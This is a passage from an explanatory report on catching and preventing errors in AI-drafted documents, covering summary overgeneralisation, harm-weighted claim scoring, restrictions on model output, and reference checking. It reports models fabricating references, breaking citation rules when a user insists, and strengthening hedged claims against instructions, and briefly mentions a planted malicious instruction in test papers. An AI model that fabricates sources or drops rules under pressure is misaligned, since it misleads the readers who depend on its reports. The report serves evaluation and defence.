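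Models with the same error rate can also make opposite mistakes. Of the clauses GPT-5.2 got wrong, 21 percent had an added condition that was not in the contract and about 5 percent were missing a real one. Of those Qwen3-32B got wrong, about 4 percent had an added condition and 24 percent were missing one. A reviewer can check an added condition against the contract, but nothing in the text shows that a non-compete clause has lost the words "within 50 miles". Yadav and Gurugubelli therefore consider GPT-5.2's errors safer for work in which a missed obligation creates liability.

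#### Research summaries that claim too much

Contracts contain few causal claims or generalisations, but research summaries are full of them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, the newest from March 2025. They counted three ways in which a summary could broaden a finding:

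- It drops the limits on who or what the finding covers, so that a result about the patients in a trial becomes a result about patients.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that "was associated" with fewer cancers "is associated" with fewer cancers.
- It turns a description into advice, so that a result in favour of a diet becomes a statement that doctors should consider the diet.

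In one case, the original conclusion was that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B omitted the doses and the 26-week period and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The original conclusion did not support the word "safe".

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by three of the models with summaries experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries. This is a smaller difference than "nearly five times more likely", the phrase used in the paper's abstract. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76 percent of the models' summaries did, which is about twice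 as likely.

When simply asked for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of 71 percent of medical abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 percent. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell to 8 percent. Some of the changes are harmless, since many readers would not object to the present tense. But sentences 2 and 5 of the briefing together make all three changes, and they would mislead the reader about whether to buy a drug.

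### How much harm an error does

Hospitals have long rated the harm from mistakes. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) lists several established scales, including one for medication errors that rates potential harm when the patient's outcome is unknown. Reviewers of a draft need a scale that rates potential harm because they hope to find errors before anyone acts on them.

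Draper and colleagues gave seven commercial AI scribes recordings of eight consultations performed by actors. Four doctors rated every error in the resulting notes from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Omissions made up 84 percent of the errors. Only 5 percent of omissions had an average rating of 4 or more, compared with 19 percent of invented statements and 18 percent of misreported facts, but omissions still accounted for 60 percent of the errors rated that high because they were so common.

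Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) found a different balance of inventions and omissions in real notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis rated 356 drafts of notes on their own patients. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3 percent, had an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. Nine drafts had a serious invention and seven had a serious omission. The method may explain the difference. Draper and colleagues compared each note with a transcript, whereas the California physicians mostly relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and could have forgotten the same details that the software left out.

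Other studies mostly agree that omissions are common and inventions more dangerous. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* found that 76 percent of the errors from five scribes were omissions. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, five of six invented statements could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care, compared with five of twelve errors of context, but these numbers are too small to show much. The largest count comes second-hand from *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which cites Asgari and colleagues' study of 12,999 sentences. About 1.5 percent of the sentences were hallucinated, and 44 percent of those could have affected care, or roughly one sentence in 155 overall.

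Omissions may matter less than their number suggests. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined six omissions in AI drafts and found that physicians writing by hand had left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. To find an omission that does matter, a reviewer has to check in reverse, from the source to the draft.

Errors in the same type of claim can differ widely in how much harm they cause. In Taylor and colleagues' list of errors, medication mistakes have harm ratings from 0 to 5. A draft that told a patient to take a drug "for one month", when the real instruction depended on the patient's condition, got a 2. One that wrongly told a patient to stay on the same dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, got a 5. A hospital that gives every claim of the same type the same rating will misrate many of them.

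### Weighting claims by harm

*VetScore* rates each claim separately. It is a method for checking AI answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts they cite, developed partly at a company that runs a veterinary question-answering service. One model rates how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating ignores whether the claim is actually right. Separately, a model decides whether the excerpts support the claim. The two results are then combined, with *h* as the harm rating:

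score = 1 − (sum of *h*^2.426 for unsupported claims ÷ sum of *h*^2.426 for all claims)

The developers chose the exponent so that claims rated 5, where errors are worst, would carry half of the total weight in a text with equal numbers of claims at each level. That requires 5^*p* = 1 + 2^*p* + 3^*p* + 4^*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 2.426.

Draper and colleagues weighted their errors on a steeper curve, e^*w* − e, where *w* is the doctors' average rating. The scales are not identical, since a 5 on theirs means a fatal error, but the difference in weights shows how much is left to judgment.

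| Rating | Example from VetScore's guidelines | VetScore weight | Draper and colleagues' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which statistical test a study used | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | How many dogs a study enrolled | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 3 | The overall response rate to a treatment | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| 4 | The first-choice drug for a disease | 28.9 | 51.9 |
| 5 | A drug dose | 49.6 | 146 |

If there is one claim at each level, the claim rated 5 has half of the total weight under VetScore's formula and two thirds under the other formula. Neither formula is based on data about patient outcomes.

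In the original hospital briefing, almost everything is unsupported, so weighting makes little difference. Weighting matters more once the hospital has corrected most of the draft. Suppose only the sentence about side effects still needs fixing. The ratings below follow VetScore's guidelines, which give a 4 to a similar statement that a heart drug had no significant cardiac effects in cats.

| Claim in the partly corrected briefing | Harm rating | Weight | Supported? |
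|---|---|---|---|
| The study had 412 patients. | 2 | 5.4 | Yes |
| The study was observational. | 2 | 5.4 | Yes |
| The readmission rate was 18 percent among treated patients. | 3 | 14.4 | Yes |
| The readmission rate was 24 percent among untreated patients. | 3 | 14.4 | Yes |
| The guideline says that drug X "may be considered" for over-65s. | 4 | 28.9 | Yes |
| No serious side effects occurred. | 4 | 28.9 | No |

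Five of the six claims are supported, for an unweighted score of 83 percent. The weighted score is 1 − 28.9 ÷ 97.4, or 70 percent. It would fall to 58 percent if a reviewer rated the side-effects claim 5, and return to 83 percent if the reviewer rated it 3. Changing this one rating by one point therefore affects the score about as much as using weights does. I would use the ratings to decide what to check and fix first, but would not rely much on the total.

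#### Agreement with experts

To test the method, the developers took 67 questions based on real queries from vets, had six models answer them with citations, and sampled 1,200 passages containing 4,986 claims. Three annotators from a group of 6 practising vets and 12 students and recent graduates rated each claim. They judged that the cited excerpts failed to support almost half of the claims.

The automated ratings correlated well with the experts' combined ratings, at up to 0.78 for support and 0.76 for harm, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Asking a model for one overall score, without splitting the passage into claims, did much worse. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, that single score had a correlation of 0.46 with the experts' overall score, compared with 0.77 for the full method.

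The harm ratings added less than this suggests. When the developers removed them and scored support alone, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79. The ratings did help in measuring the total unsupported risk in a passage instead of its share. Removing them there lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. The total is probably the better guide for a hospital deciding which draft needs a doctor's time, since a long draft with three dangerous claims needs more work than a short draft with one.

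### What readers and checkers miss

There is less evidence on what readers notice. In the emergency department study, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the statement, and the least experienced one left it in. At Davis, physicians made no changes to 15 percent of the 960 AI-drafted notes with editing data, although many of those notes may have needed none.

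These physicians had far more information than most readers do. A doctor who has just seen the patient can remember whether there was a splint, but a manager reading the hospital briefing has probably read neither the study nor the guideline. "Should be offered" looks like ordinary guideline language, and "no serious side effects occurred" is what readers expect in a briefing that recommends a drug. Claims that fit readers' expectations need the most careful checking, because nobody else is likely to catch the errors in them.

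Automated checks miss some of the most dangerous errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single errors of 13 types in AI answers to medical questions and scored the answers with standard marking schemes. On all three sets of questions, the most common result was an unchanged score. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as blood pressure targets, were among the errors that the schemes caught least often, although clinicians agreed that both could change a patient's care. A marking scheme cannot list every number that an answer might get wrong.

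Checking claims one at a time against search results worked better. Among answers whose scores had not changed, this method listed the planted error as a claim in 89 percent of cases and flagged it in 88 percent of those. But it also flagged something in 55 percent of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were right.

Omissions are even harder for automated checkers to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges would score a flawed clinical note below a correct version. The judges did so in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may be better suited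 to checking for omissions.

Yadav and Gurugubelli had several copies of a small model debate each extracted clause before accepting it. The number of invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but the number of real clauses with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641. A law firm with a similar tool should have its lawyers focus on checking what the clauses say, since the software can already remove many of the invented ones.

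### When the harm ratings are wrong

There is strong evidence that harm ratings are uncertain, so a reviewer who skips the low-rated claims could miss serious errors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, VetScore's annotators reached 0.62 on whether a claim was supported but only 0.46 on how harmful it might be. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, pairs of clinical reviewers agreed in 69 percent of cases on whether a planted error would change diagnosis or treatment.

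Written definitions help graders agree on which details matter. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of details in clinical notes without definitions, the models barely agreed, at 0.18 on a similar scale. Two models with a written guide reached 0.66, though the models and details were different, so the guide may not explain the whole difference. In *VetScore*, the models' agreement with experts on harm also fell when a simple guide replaced the detailed one, from 0.73 to 0.66 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

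Even with better definitions, a rater who sees claims one at a time will misjudge some of them, because the harm from a claim depends on the claims around it. VetScore's guidelines give the example of a sentence stating that the highest dose tested was 8 mg/kg. Alone, it describes how a study was run and gets a 1. If the text also reports no adverse effects at any dose, a vet will conclude from the two sentences that 8 mg/kg is safe, so the first sentence gets a 4.

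Study design is an even better example, and VetScore rates it too low. Its instructions to the rating model put study design at level 1, on the grounds that no practitioner would use it directly in treatment. But if the hospital briefing wrongly called the study a randomised trial, the case for drug X would look far stronger than it is. Claims about how a study was done should be rated at least as high as the conclusions that depend on them.

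The objection is right about skipping claims, and *VetScore* itself warns against filtering them out entirely. The objection is much less persuasive against using ratings to decide which claims to check first. Reviewers with limited time will check some claims more carefully than others anyway, and without ratings they will probably favour the ones that come first or are easiest to look up. Raters should see the whole passage, and where they disagree, the higher rating should stand.

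Some claims rated low-risk still need checking. Suppose reviewers set aside 600 of a document's 1,000 claims as low-risk, and 6 of these are serious errors. Checking 60 of the 600 at random gives a 47 percent chance of finding at least one error. That is poor protection for a single document, but over ten similar documents the chance is above 99 percent, so the hospital would soon learn that its ratings were unreliable.

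For the original briefing, I would check the guideline quotation first. It could change how doctors treat patients, managers are unlikely to spot the error, and comparing the wording takes a minute. The side-effects claim is just as dangerous but takes longer to check, because someone has to read the whole study to confirm that it doesn't mention side effects. The causal claim and the 18 percent figure come next, and both can be checked in one reading of the study's methods and results. The recommendation can wait until the hospital knows which of the premises behind it are correct, and the number of patients can go into the random sample.

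## Restricting what the model may write

Many of the riskiest sentences in a draft are ones the model didn't need to write. A restriction is a rule, applied before or during drafting, that stops the model from freely writing a certain kind of sentence, called the restricted class. An organisation can restrict a class in four ways.

| Restriction | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The model may not write the sentence at all. | A law firm bars predictions of how a judge will rule. |
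| Fixed form | The model may write the sentence only with certain parts in place. | Every contract deadline must name the clause, the date and the event that starts the clock. |
| Insertion | Software supplies the part most likely to be wrong. | A statistics office prints every figure directly from its database. |
| Reservation | Only a named person may write the sentence. | A minister's office writes any promise to spend money. |

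A restriction on wording can be stricter than a check against the source. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) applied a trained classifier to the conclusions of 81,132 observational studies and found a causal claim in 31 percent of them. If a draft repeated one of those claims, a checker would pass it because the source makes the same claim, but a ban on causal wording for observational studies would block it.

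### Banning a class of sentence

Models often make unjustified causal claims that they can avoid when prompted differently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, on six business scenarios in which the evidence could not establish causation. When the prompt called for academic scrutiny, the models avoided unsupported causal claims in 92 to 100 percent of answers. When it called for practical advice, they did so in 7 to 18 percent of answers, and among the prompts that requested a recommendation or a rationale, in only 1 of 200. A follow-up message telling them to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71 to 100 percent of cases. A hospital briefing is practical advice, so a model will probably omit this caution unless a rule requires it.

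The simplest way to ban something is to say so in the model's instructions, but this is also the least reliable. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a small open model and found that telling it not to use a word often led it to use that word. Software can instead block a word during drafting by setting the probability of its fragments to zero.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any of a list of related words. With instructions alone, two small open models followed the rules in 72 to 97 percent of descriptions, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. With blocking, they followed the rules in 82 to 98.5 percent, and in almost all the remaining failures the model used the word it was describing, which the software had not blocked.

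Blocking specific words does not stop a model from expressing the same meaning in other words. A model that cannot write "prevents readmissions" can still write "keeps patients out of hospital", which defeats the rule. To ban the meaning, an organisation needs a classifier that assesses whole sentences, and the classifier will also make mistakes.

### Fixed forms and placeholders

A fixed form gives the model something acceptable to write when it lacks evidence. *ProCARE* (2026), which automates reports on medical data, requires every factual sentence to come with a record of its evidence or become a statement of a limitation. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested a similar rule, under which the model could cite only the papers supplied and had to leave a visible placeholder wherever they did not cover a topic.

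To pressure the model to break the rule, each task supplied four real papers and requested a literature review on six topics, with at least one citation for each, but none of the papers covered the last two topics. Without the rule, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of the 135 references it cited. Of these, 7 had identifiers that did not resolve, and 27 had a real paper's identifier with the wrong authors or year. GPT-4o mini fabricated no references, but it wrote confidently about all 60 of its uncovered topics without citing anything. With the rule, neither model fabricated a reference, and they left placeholders for 88 of the 90 uncovered topics.

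A citation rule has to cover uncited sentences too, as GPT-4o mini's uncited prose shows. Otherwise a model can satisfy the rule by citing less.

The rule was only an instruction, and in smaller follow-up tests it became less effective later in the writing process. Jha and colleagues gave the models carefully worded paragraphs and told them to make the text more compelling. About 60 percent of revisions strengthened the claims even when the rules forbade it, mostly by dropping words such as "may". In another test, the user insisted that an editor would not accept placeholders. GPT-4o mini then supplied a forbidden citation for 72 percent of the topics that the supplied papers did not cover, and GPT-5.2 did so for 8 percent. A malicious instruction hidden among the supplied papers had no effect on either model.

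Both models come from one company and neither is current, so the percentages will have changed. But users who want the document finished are a more common threat than hidden instructions, and every organisation has such users. Software can reject any citation outside the approved list, however often the user insists.

### Numbers inserted by software

A model can write a reference to a number instead of the number itself. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, in which the model receives a table of data and writes prose with field names in place of the values. For the hospital briefing, it would write "the readmission rate was [treated patients, readmission rate]", and software would then replace the field name with 18 percent, so the model could not mistype the digits.

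Models in 2023 could already do this well. In summaries of basketball games, more than 99.5 percent of their references pointed to the right field. Searching the table afterwards for each number in the text found the right field less than half the time, because the same number often appears in several places. In a study with 60 participants, links showing where each number came from made checking 20 percent faster, but participants caught no more errors.

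*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) puts the safeguard in the software that displays the text. The model writes a number and attaches the identifier of a database entry. The software compares the number with that entry and marks the number as verified only if they match. A number without an identifier still appears, but without the mark.

What counts as a match depends on the document. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, gives the example of economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, which the database records as 5.69201612823412 percent. A model wrote 5.69 percent, and the software flagged it because the rule required exact equality. Rounding to two decimal places would have accepted it, and rounding to a whole number would also have accepted 6. A further option accepts an approximate number if the text contains a word such as "about" and

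|*v* − *v*\*| ≤ max(*δ*, *ρ*|*v*\*|)

where *v* is the number in the text, *v*\* is the number in the database, *δ* is a fixed margin and *ρ* is a proportional one. With *δ* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 2 percent, the margin here is about 0.11, so "about 5.8 percent" passes and "about 6 percent" fails. For a drug dose, only an exact match makes sense.

#### A link to the data is not enough

Linking a number to its source protects against errors much less than inserting the number directly from the source. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built at Stanford, that writes research reports from large databases and cites a database query for its numerical claims. One of the researchers checked 50 of these claims, from 18 reports on armed conflict. None of the queries was clearly wrong, but 10 percent of the claims did not match the result of the query they cited,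 and another 4 percent were uncertain. With only 50 claims checked, the true rate of mismatches could plausibly be between 4 and 21 percent.

The likely reason is that a model still drafts each section from the query results, and models then check, revise and polish the draft. Any of those steps can change a number or the claim made about it. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter rule for results tables in AI-written research. Software compares every cell with a list of measured values and blanks any that differ by more than 1 percent. It does not check the prose.

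Two numbers can also be correct but not comparable. In the DataSTORM experiments, two queries used different columns to define "political violence", so the same phrase referred to different sets of events. In another pair, one query measured the scale of a conflict by counting events and the other by counting deaths. Inserting the numbers would not have fixed this, because each is correct for its own query. The researchers added a step that makes queries consistent, which raised the average consistency score from 0.41 to 0.55 out of 1.

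#### Fixing the meaning along with the number

The first sentence of the hospital briefing would pass the checks in both SymGen and Proof-Carrying Numbers, even though it is wrong. "Drug X cut readmissions by [treated patients, readmission rate]" refers to a real value, 18, but that is the readmission rate among treated patients, not the reduction. A "verified" mark next to the 18 would make the error more convincing. The correct difference, 6 percentage points, is not in the study's table, so software has to calculate it. SymGen allows such calculations, whereas Solatorio leaves them to future work.

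In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) fix each claim in full before any prose is written. Software builds a list of permitted claims from the results of an analysis. Each entry includes the claim's source, its numbers, the direction of the effect and the strongest wording allowed. Rules that detect known statistical traps can then weaken the permitted wording but never strengthen it. Software prints the numbers and directions, and the model writes only the text that connects them.

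One of their examples is a brain-scan study that compared obese people with people of normal weight. The groups differed in 10,041 connections between brain regions, but in only 8 after the analysis adjusted for body mass index, the measure used to define the groups. A model writing freely could report the 10,041 as an effect of obesity. The permitted claim includes both numbers and rules out the phrase "independent obesity effect".

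The researchers also had people check 120 clinical trial reports from each of seven methods for reversed results, such as an increase reported as a decrease. Among reports with a clear direction, 12 percent of those written freely had a reversed result. The rate was highest, at 14.3 percent, for a template in which the model chose the values and software printed them. The method with fixed claims produced no reversals.

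That zero is less impressive because human annotators had already labelled the direction of every result, and the software only copied the label into the report. The test also left out trials that found no significant difference, which are easy to misreport. The template's poor result is more informative because it shows that a model can still get the meaning of numbers backwards when software prints them.

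### Quotations and references copied by software

Quotations are the easiest text to restrict. Software divides the source into passages, the model picks one, and the software copies it. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a question-answering system, VerbatimRAG, that returns only passages copied this way. Because the model only selects the passage, it cannot change "may be considered" to "should be offered" when quoting a guideline, but it can still pick a passage that does not support the claim next to it.

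Some evidence suggests that staying close to the source's wording helps more generally. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) examined 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three other models judged whether each video's transcript, title and description supported the claim. Depending on the judge and the subject, 3.7 to 18.7 percent of claims were unsupported, mostly because they added a specific detail or overstated what the video said. For every judge and subject, claims were more often unsupported when they shared fewer nouns with the video's text or were further from the transcript in meaning.

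This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the method. The judges read text and did not watch the videos, and a claim about something shown on screen will share few words with the transcript. In a follow-up on 997 claims, about half of them previously judged unsupported, a model that could also see the video moved roughly 125 into the supported group. But most of the unsupported claims stayed unsupported, so the pattern is probably real but weaker than measured.

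#### Reference lists from a registry

Software can build the reference list too. It keeps a registry of the works the system retrieved. When the model cites an entry, the software fills in the bibliographic details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a tool that fetches those details from publishers' records, and *PaperClaw* (2026) gives its writing model only entries that have passed a check against scholarly indexes.

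FirstPrinciples, which makes AI tools for research, used its checking system CiteVerify to measure the effect of a registry. In *Lab Notes*, two of its developers, Sadeghi and Khajavi, compared two versions of a report generator on 46 physics reports. In one version a model wrote the references, and in the other they came from the registry.

| | Model-written references | Registry |
|---|---|---|
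| References | 725 | 907 |
| Flagged for wrong details | 10 | 2 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 0 |
| Pairs of claim and cited source | 3,293 | 4,611 |
| Pairs in which the source contradicts the claim | 65 (2.0%) | 86 (1.9%) |

The registry's design should prevent fabricated references, so the drop from two to zero is believable despite the small numbers. The drop in wrong details is harder to interpret because CiteVerify also matched the second set of references by web address alone. The developer reported these results from single runs.

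The most important result, in the last row, is that the share of citations that contradicted their claim barely changed. A registry guarantees that the cited work exists, but the model still selects which work to cite for each sentence.

### Sentences reserved for a person

Some sentences, such as a recommendation to treat patients or a promise to spend money, need an author who can be held accountable for them. An organisation can reserve such a sentence for a person by giving the document an empty, labelled field that the drafting model cannot fill. The software can also block the document's release until a named person has completed the field.

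Software can easily keep the model from filling in the recommendation field, but it can't easily keep the model from favouring an option in the surrounding text. A model that may not recommend drug X can still call the evidence "encouraging" and put the guideline's most favourable sentence last. The person may also paste in a recommendation from a chatbot, and the software can record only who filled in the field, not who composed the text.

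### The hospital briefing under four rules

Suppose the hospital adopts these rules for its briefings:

1. The model may not use causal verbs for the results of an observational study. It must name the study's design and give the result for each group, with the numbers inserted from a table.
2. Quotations appear only by insertion from a numbered paragraph of the source.
3. The model may not claim that something is absent unless the text gives the search behind the claim, including the documents and the search terms.
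4. A clinician writes any recommendation.

| Original draft | Draft under the rules |
|---|---|
| A study of 412 patients found that drug X cut readmissions by 18 percent. | In an observational study of 412 patients, the readmission rate was 18 percent among those who took drug X and 24 percent among those who did not. |
| Drug X prevents readmissions. | (Removed) |
| The national guideline says that drug X "should be offered" to over-65s. | The national guideline says that drug X "may be considered" for over-65s. |
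| No serious side effects occurred. | A search of the study and the guideline for "side effect", "adverse" and "safety" found no mention of side effects. |
| The hospital should adopt drug X. | Recommendation: (for the clinician to complete) |

Different rules removed the five errors, and one almost remained. The first sentence was corrected by the required form, which calls for a rate for each group and has no place for a reduction of 18 percent. Inserting the numbers did not correct that sentence, because 18 percent was a real value.

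Other errors can still get in. If the person who entered the study's results swapped 18 and 24, the software would repeat the mistake in every sentence that used those numbers. The quotation could come from the right guideline but leave out a later paragraph that excludes patients with kidney disease. The search would miss a study that reported "three cases of severe bleeding" without using any of the search terms. Even a thorough search that finds nothing shows only that the documents don't report the harm, so the clinician still does not know whether the drug is safe.

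Managers may also conclude from the two readmission rates that the drug works, unless the briefing explains what "observational" implies. None of the four rules requires that explanation.

### What restrictions cost

The new briefing is more accurate but less useful, because it no longer includes recommendations, the part the managers most wanted. The clinician has to write those. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) measured this trade-off in answers that ranged from copied extracts to free paraphrase by GPT-4 with a search tool. The paraphrased answers scored more than 200 percent higher for perceived usefulness, but their citations covered less than half as much of the text. People also took three times as long to check a paraphrased sentence as one built from quotations.

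These results suggest restricting only the sentences in which an error would do real harm. The model should quote the guideline, but it can write the background paragraph on why hospitals worry about readmissions in its own words.

Setting up the stricter methods also takes work. According to Fan and colleagues, each new field needs its own format for claims, list of named entities, list of statistical risks and patterns for detecting them. That work is worthwhile for a hospital that produces the same kind of briefing every week, but probably not for a single policy paper. Once set up, the method can be faster than free writing. Their brain-scan reports took 77 seconds each, compared with 112 for free writing, because the model had less to write.

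Rewording is a harder problem to solve. If the hospital's software searched for a list of causal verbs, it would allow the misleading sentence "Patients on drug X stayed well for longer", which contains none of them but still suggests an effect. It would also block "this study cannot show that drug X prevents readmissions", which is the warning the managers need.

A classifier that judges meaning should do better, but it has to make distinctions that are not obvious. The classifier in *Causal Language in Observational Studies* sorts sentences into four levels: causal ("leads to"), conditionally causal ("may lead to"), correlational ("is associated with") and neither. If the hospital bans only the first level, the model can still write that drug X "may prevent readmissions", which most readers will take as mild encouragement to buy it. If the hospital also bans the second, the model can no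 longer explain why anyone is interested in the drug.

The hospital can reduce these errors by using the classifier for fewer decisions. A study's design does not depend on the wording of the draft, so a person can record it once, when the study enters the system. The classifier then runs only on sentences that cite observational studies. A statistician can write one standard warning about what such studies can show, and the software can insert it after every observational result without running it through the classifier. Flagged sentences should go back to the author, because automatic deletion would sometimes remove a caveat and leave the claim it qualified.

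## Requiring citations and checking that the cited source exists

Under the hospital's rules, numbers and quotations come from a known source, but the model still writes the rest of the briefing freely. A citation requirement, a rule that certain sentences must cite a source, covers that text.

### What a citation requirement specifies

An organisation first has to decide which sentences need a citation. The simplest rule is to require one for every claim. This also catches the confident, uncited prose that GPT-4o mini wrote when it had no papers on a topic. Exempting definitions does little harm, but common knowledge is a riskier exemption because "no serious side effects occurred" looks like common knowledge to anyone who expects it to be true.

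The organisation also has to decide how precise the pointer must be.

| Pointer | Example for the guideline sentence | What the reviewer has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The national guideline | The whole guideline |
| Page | The national guideline, page 31 | One page |
| Passage | The national guideline, paragraph 4.2, "may be considered" | One paragraph and the text around it |

Paragraph numbers work better than page numbers, which can differ between the printed version, the website and a saved copy.

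Finally, the requirement needs a rule for when the model has no source. Software can block the document's release, delete the sentence or print a visible placeholder. This rule matters because requiring citations can itself produce bad references. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without them more often led to unsupported claims.

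Thirty-six documents is a small sample, but the result makes sense. A model that must cite ten works and has only four will probably make up some of the other six. Citation requirements should therefore never set a minimum number of references and should always allow a placeholder.

### Four questions about a citation

A citation can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own check.

| Question | How the hospital briefing could fail | How to find out |
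|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | It cites a trial that nobody ran. | Search several databases, then ask for a copy. |
| Do the details match? | It cites the real study with the wrong authors or year. | Compare the citation with the publisher's record. |
| Did the drafting model have the work? | It cites a real trial that the manager never supplied. | Compare the citation with a log of the documents supplied or retrieved. |
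| Does the work support the claim? | It cites the guideline for "should be offered". | Read the passage. |

Software can do most of the checking of whether a cited source exists, whether the citation's details are correct, and whether the source is available. Whether the source supports the claim is harder to judge because that depends on what the source means.

### How to check that a work exists

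The check starts with the identifier. Most recent journal articles have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that the publisher registers, and many medical articles also have a PubMed number. Software looks up the code and retrieves the record. A code with no record may be invented or mistyped. If there is a record, the software still has to compare it with the citation, because the code may belong to a different article. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found such a mismatch in a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The paper cited a real article about an AI agent called WebVoyager, but it listed the article's authors as John Doe and Jane Smith and gave another article's identifier.

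If the identifier is missing or leads to the wrong record, the software searches for the title in several databases. Titles rarely match exactly, so it scores their similarity and accepts any score above a threshold. A strict threshold rejects real works with abbreviated titles, while a loose one accepts "Attention Is All You Want" as a match for the well-known paper "Attention Is All You Need". After finding a match, the software compares the authors, year and journal, allowing for initials, accents and differences between a preprint (a version posted before peer review) and the published article.

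A search can fail even when the cited work exists. The database may be offline or reject the request, and software that treats an error message as "no record" will flag real works as missing.

Databases also leave out many real works, such as local guidelines, government reports and old books. For these, the drafter should supply a copy or a link to the publisher's page, and a reviewer should keep it with the document. If nobody can produce the work, the hospital should remove the citation, even without proof that somebody invented it, because a source that no reader can consult is useless as evidence.

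Some databases list works that do not exist. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes how Google Scholar creates records marked "[CITATION]" for works found only in other papers' reference lists. One such record was for a nonexistent work attributed to two real researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva. Papers from 2019 and 2021 had cited it before ChatGPT was released, so a chatbot probably did not invent it. A record should count as evidence that a work exists only if it comes from a publisher, a library or someone else who has the work.

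### HALLMARK, a test of reference checkers

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well software checks references. Its benchmark has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct, mostly from machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering real references. They generated others with language models, wrote some by hand to fool particular checks, and collected 108 from real incidents. The faulty references cover 14 types of error.

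| Effort a person needs to find the error | Types of error |
|---|---|
| One simple check | DOI that leads nowhere; invented conference or journal; placeholder authors; date in the future |
| Comparing several details | Real authors with an invented title; real paper with the wrong venue; real title with another paper's authors; preprint cited as a conference paper; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; author list with names missing |
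| Closer investigation | Title changed by a word or two; realistic but entirely invented work; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

The benchmark contains similar numbers of most types of faulty reference, but real errors are less evenly spread across them. Of 72 real faulty references that Kim and colleagues sorted by type, 40 cited entirely invented works.

The table gives results for some of the tools on 1,119 references. The last column shows the share of flags that would be correct if 2 percent of references were faulty.

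| Tool | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged | Flags that are right at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
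| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35.3% |

The models without search had to judge each reference from memory. They did worst on real titles with the wrong authors and on titles with a word or two changed, which look normal to a reader who doesn't know the exact details.

The models also tended to flag references to papers newer than their training data. Eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5 and 88.7 percent of the correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025. All eleven models tested on biomedical papers from 2026 flagged at least 94 percent of the correct references, and they gave the date as the reason for 89 percent of these false alarms. None of the models is its developer's newest, but any model working from memory will eventually have to check papers that are not in its training data.

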